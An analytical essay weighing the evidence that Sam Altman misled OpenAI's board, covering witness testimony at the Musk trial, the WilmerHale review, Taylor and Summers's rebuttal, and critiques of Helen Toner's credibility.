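At trial Molo named four people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Their testimony is weaker evidence if they learned of the same event from the same person. Suppose each witness has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about an event. The chance that three witnesses are all wrong is one in a thousand if they observed it separately, but one in ten if two of them are repeating what the third told them.

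The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is the clearest case of several people relying on one source. Sutskever put it in his memo and McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", but the screenshots came from Murati. If she misunderstood Kwon, everyone who relied on her was wrong too. The screenshots help because they show messages written at the time rather than later recollections, but Murati chose which ones to pass on. Speaking to Kwon would have given the directors an independent second source.

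The other allegations don't depend on her. Toner checked the three approvals herself, McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, and Sutskever heard one side of what Altman was telling him and Pachocki. Separate episodes with different first-hand witnesses are better evidence of a pattern than four people describing one episode. Two of the allegations are also oddly similar, in that Kwon and McCauley, according to the people who checked, had not said what Altman attributed to them.

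### Altman's answers

Altman has mostly answered in general terms. He disputed Toner's recollection in 2024 and denied under oath in 2026 that he had been trying to deceive the board. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said there were probably times in his life when he had not (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He rejected the four witnesses' assessments, though he said he did not know what they had testified, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice).

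Some of this vagueness was not Altman's fault. The directors had told him only that he was not consistently candid and had refused to explain, so he could not answer the particular charges before they fired him. Molo's cross-examination also did little to clarify them. He spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman dishonest before the judge asked him to move on. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called Musk's case "character assassination". Savitt had a point, in that a list of people who distrust Altman is not evidence of what he told the board.

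Altman did give a specific answer about the Startup Fund. Toner had testified that he had "a financial stake in the fund". Altman testified that he never received any money from it and had held the position temporarily for tax reasons, as the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Robertson and colleagues). Financial records could show which of them is right.

Reporters at the trial recorded no similar answer from Altman about the three safety approvals or about McCauley. A misunderstanding could easily explain what he said about the approvals, and perhaps what he said about Kwon's advice. It is harder to see how a misunderstanding could have led him to tell Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave, if McCauley had said nothing of the kind.

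## The WilmerHale review, the new board's rebuttal and doubts about Toner as a witness

OpenAI's main answer to Toner has been that outside lawyers have already examined the firing. On 8 December 2023 the Special Committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. The company published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The same day it returned Altman to the board, added three new directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

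WilmerHale concluded that the prior board had been entitled to fire Altman and had described its reasons accurately in its public statement. But it also concluded that the board had rushed the decision, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. OpenAI's summary of the review contains no finding on whether Altman had told the board the truth and mentions none of the incidents Toner described, so both sides have had to argue from a few phrases.

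### What the published findings mean

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the prior board led to the firing. This is consistent with Toner's account, since she said the directors could no longer believe him. But the phrase would fit whether Altman lied or the directors became suspicious without good reason. Hartree made this point in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, against readers who took the phrase as a polite way of calling Altman a liar.

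The finding about the board's public statement helps Toner more. The board had said that Altman's lack of candour was hindering its work, and WilmerHale concluded that this statement "accurately recounted" the directors' rationales. If so, they fired him because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that he was not candid. This counts against theories that the complaint about candour was a pretext for something else, such as revenge for his attempt to remove Toner.

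WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that it did not require the board to fire him. That leaves open whether he deserved to be fired. Hartree thought the firm probably meant that the law did not require his removal, and he was unsure whether lying to directors in the way Toner alleged would have changed that. Some readers inferred that WilmerHale had found no lies, but that follows only if OpenAI's board had to dismiss a chief executive who lied to it, and no such rule is public. In the same sentence, WilmerHale said the board had acted within its "broad discretion". Together, these findings mean that the board was free to fire Altman or keep him, which could be true whether he had done nothing wrong or had behaved fairly badly.

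WilmerHale's finding about safety seems to contradict Toner most directly. The firm concluded that the board's decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security", the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company told investors, customers and business partners. Toner, however, had complained that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

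These can both be true. Suppose an airline's directors learn that the chief executive told them three aircraft had passed inspection when only one had. They might well fire him without believing any of the aircraft was unsafe, because they could no longer rely on what he told them about inspections. Toner's complaint was similar. Nearly all her charges were about what Altman told the board, and WilmerHale's list of things that did not cause the firing leaves that out.

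Safety still had some bearing on the firing. McCauley testified that Altman's claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements was a factor, and Toner said under oath that Altman had not been candid with the board about safety risks. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported that Sutskever also attributed his part in the firing to a worry that Altman's behaviour was bad for the safe development of AI. The directors cared more about Altman's candour because of what OpenAI was building. WilmerHale's finding is consistent with this if it means only that the board was not acting on a belief that a product was dangerous, but it would be hard to defend if it meant that safety had nothing to do with the decision.

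### Taylor and Summers's reply

Taylor relied on the safety finding when he answered Toner's podcast interview in May 2024. In the part of his statement that PYMNTS quoted, he only repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused the firing. Toner had not claimed that any of them caused it, so this did not answer her.

He and Summers went further in a reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist, writing that the review "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. The sentence they quoted in support was about the prior board's motives. They treated it as a judgement about whether safety concerns would have justified the decision, and widened "product safety or security" to cover every kind of AI safety concern, neither of which the published findings support.

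They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. This first-hand evidence is a good reason to think he dealt well with the new board in early 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about the years before. Altman had just been fired over doubts about his candour, so he had good reason to be careful with the new directors. Directors are also badly placed to notice what a chief executive leaves out. The previous board worked with him for well over a year before it learned who owned the Startup Fund.

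Taylor and Summers broadly disputed Toner's claims but contradicted few specific ones. Like Altman, they argued that ChatGPT was a research release built on an existing model. Neither they nor Altman said that he had told the board about it.

A better point in their favour is that Toner and McCauley had given the review "ample input". WilmerHale had therefore heard Toner's side, and the new board kept Altman anyway. They regretted that she kept returning to matters the review had already examined thoroughly. How much this should count against her depends on what the lawyers found and how much of it they passed on.

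Taylor testified at the trial on 11 May 2026, after Nadella and Sutskever. Wang's report of the day mentions Taylor's appearance but nothing he said about the review or Toner.

### The missing written report

In their Economist article, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. It now seems there was no written report. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent about a year and a half investigating Altman for The New Yorker and spoke to more than 100 people. Farrow said in an April 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that they had confirmed the findings were "kept to oral briefings". OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words.

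Farrow said that many legal experts found this extraordinary and many people inside the company found it shocking. He pointed out that WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. The directors who left in November 2023 had made an investigation a condition of their departure, so they had some reason to feel cheated if it left nothing anyone else could read.

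Some points count in favour of the lawyers and the new directors. Hartree's impression was that companies rarely publish internal investigations, and that OpenAI's summary was about as detailed as usual. He thought law firms normally report facts and legal conclusions and let the client decide whether someone behaved well enough to keep the job. He also saw some irony in Toner's complaint, because her own board had been criticised for explaining so little. These points help explain why OpenAI might keep a report private, but not why nobody wrote one. That also has an ordinary explanation, since regulators and opponents in lawsuits can demand documents, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time.

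OpenAI disclosed in March 2024 that WilmerHale had briefed the Special Committee several times, and it did not mention a written report. Lawyers can investigate thoroughly and still report orally, but outsiders cannot check an oral report, and directors who join later cannot read it.

Accounts also differ on who heard the findings. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. Someone with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought Altman's statement was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed, and said that some directors now think they should have had the briefing. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but OpenAI could easily settle the question by saying who was present. Summers left the board in November 2025, as Metz reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein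 ties* (2025), so Taylor is the only member of the Special Committee still on the board.

One of the better arguments against Toner depends partly on how many directors knew the review's findings. Hartree reasoned in 2024 that if WilmerHale had found something egregious, the new board would have fired Altman. He counted at least five directors who had presumably read the report and still thought Altman was the right chief executive, and he suggested adding Nadella as a sixth. If the lawyers briefed only Taylor and Summers, as few as two directors may have backed Altman with full knowledge of the findings.

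D'Angelo may be a better example. Taylor announced in March 2024 that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier and knew much of the evidence himself. If D'Angelo had objected, he would have lost the vote two to one, and he may have wanted to avoid another crisis. Still, his staying on suggests he, at least, thought he could oversee Altman.

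The committee's independence is harder to judge. According to GeekWire, court filings show that Altman himself proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo during the negotiations over his return, while Microsoft executives were discussing possible directors among themselves. Taylor and Summers have said that the former board asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, since the departing directors had to agree to any deal. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asks Sutskever whether he has any reason to doubt the two men's independence, and he says no. He adds that he was too removed from the process to judge the investigation itself, although the lawyers conducting it interviewed him.

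Even an independent committee would have found it hard to recommend firing Altman again. Most of the staff had threatened to leave when he was fired, and his return had ended the crisis. Taylor and Summers therefore had a strong reason to keep him unless the evidence against him was very bad, though that doesn't mean they ignored evidence.

### Toner's motives and her distance from the company

Toner had personal reasons to think badly of Altman. He had tried to push her off the board weeks before she voted to fire him, and she lost her seat when he came back. She also has a reputation to defend, because the firing failed and many people blamed her for it.

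Toner replies that the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman when he tried to remove her. The timing comes from her own account, but Sutskever's evidence makes it plausible, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Her quarrel with Altman also doesn't explain why others made similar complaints. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said most of the people he and Marantz spoke to had found they could not rely on what Altman told them. Marantz said they had found no single smoking gun, only an accumulation of smaller incidents, which is also how Toner describes the case.

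Altman has conceded part of this. Farrow told The Verge that Altman attributed the complaints to wanting to please people and disliking conflict, which he said had caused him problems, especially earlier in his career. This is not an admission that he lied to the board. The number of critics is not proof either, because the reporters also found that Altman's rivals were spreading damaging stories about him that turned out to be unsupported.

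OpenAI's lawyer instead suggested that Toner knew too little about the company. The lawyer asked Sutskever where Toner had lived and how often she came to board meetings in person. He believed she had lived in Washington at least part of the time, and said she attended some meetings in person but probably not all. He thought she had "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations but found it hard to say how much. A director who is rarely in the office could mistake a startup's informality for concealment. But such a director also depends heavily on the chief executive for information, and Toner's main complaint was about the information Altman gave the board.

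### Acting without hearing Altman

The fairest criticism of Toner and her colleagues is probably that they handled the firing badly. WilmerHale faulted the process, and Sutskever, who had wanted the firing more than anyone, agreed that it was "rushed". He attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. Farrow said that some of them now acknowledge receiving bad legal advice. The board reduced its case to one phrase about candour and then stopped taking calls, so neither reporters nor investors could find out what Altman was supposed to have done.

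Toner's fear that Altman would undermine the board is a reason for keeping the plan secret until the directors were ready to act. It does not explain why they could not have put their specific concerns to him on the day they fired him, or explained their decision to Microsoft afterwards.

The directors' haste bears more on whether the firing was wise than on whether Toner is telling the truth, but it also affects the evidence. If they had asked Altman in November 2023 about the three safety approvals or about what Kwon had told him, he would have had to answer while everyone's memory was fresh. Because they settled on the worst explanation without hearing his, some questions may now be impossible to answer.

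### Nadella and the staff

Altman's supporters also point out that the people with the most at stake wanted him back. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Nadella offered Altman a job within three days, which would be odd if he thought Altman was a liar. Hartree considered this argument but thought Nadella might have seen evidence of lying and decided that keeping Altman was still in Microsoft's interest.

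A third explanation, that nobody had shown Nadella the evidence, fits better. According to Farrow, Nadella could not get an explanation from anyone, and he called Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who could not find out either. Nadella complained at the time about not being informed. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying "Surprises are bad" and reports that he wanted changes to how OpenAI was governed.

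At the trial, Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Wang reported his testimony that Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI, asked the board for clarity and prepared to hire Altman and his staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had played a key part in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Whatever its purpose, Microsoft's offer to hire everyone who left put heavy pressure on the directors. But on either account Nadella was protecting a large investment with little information, so his support for Altman is poor evidence that Toner is wrong.

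The same is true of most employees who signed the letter, and of many investors. Farrow said some significant investors who fought for Altman's return now think they would have been more worried if they had known the full complaints, though others have not changed their minds. Murati is a more useful witness for Altman on this point, because she had supplied much of the evidence and still wanted him to stay.

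### The merger talks with Anthropic

Sutskever's deposition gave Toner's critics a new argument. He testified that on a call the weekend after the firing, probably on the Saturday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then spoke to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once.

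Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were much more supportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a conflict of interest by asking about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Toner's October paper had also praised Anthropic. Someone could conclude from these facts that she wanted to hand OpenAI to a rival.

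Toner testified, more mildly, that the merger was worth considering. She could still have been the most supportive director on the call, since Sutskever did not remember anyone definitely advocating it. The board had just lost its chief executive and faced a revolt, so it is not very surprising that it considered merging with a company led by former OpenAI staff.

Sutskever placed the merger proposal after the firing. He had heard speculation about earlier contact but knew of nothing definite. More importantly, he had pushed for Altman's removal himself and strongly opposed the merger, so a wish to help Anthropic cannot explain his vote. The talks may be a reason to question Toner's judgement about what should have happened next, but they give little reason to doubt what she said about Altman.

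People who think the firing was a mistake may be more troubled by another exchange Sutskever remembered, in which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was certain that she was wrong in this case.

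Her remark makes sense for a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity rather than to the company, since such a board might have to let the company fail. But it suggests she was willing to accept much more damage to the company than most of her colleagues were. People who disagree with her about that can reject her decision without thinking she has misreported anything.

### The Y Combinator story

Toner's weakest claim, based only on press reports, is that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, publicly denied this after the podcast. He said the firm had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and that Altman had chosen OpenAI.

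If Graham is right, "fired" was the wrong word. The directors had also read the third-hand version in the Sutskever memo, which blamed Altman's departure from Y Combinator on his "creating chaos" and setting people against each other. Sutskever and Murati complained of much the same faults at OpenAI, so the story must have seemed to confirm what the directors already believed.

Toner should have been more careful before repeating such a serious claim to a large audience. Her failure to do so is a good reason to give little weight to her secondhand claims. It has much less bearing on her account of what Altman told her, or of what she found when she asked for proof of the safety approvals.
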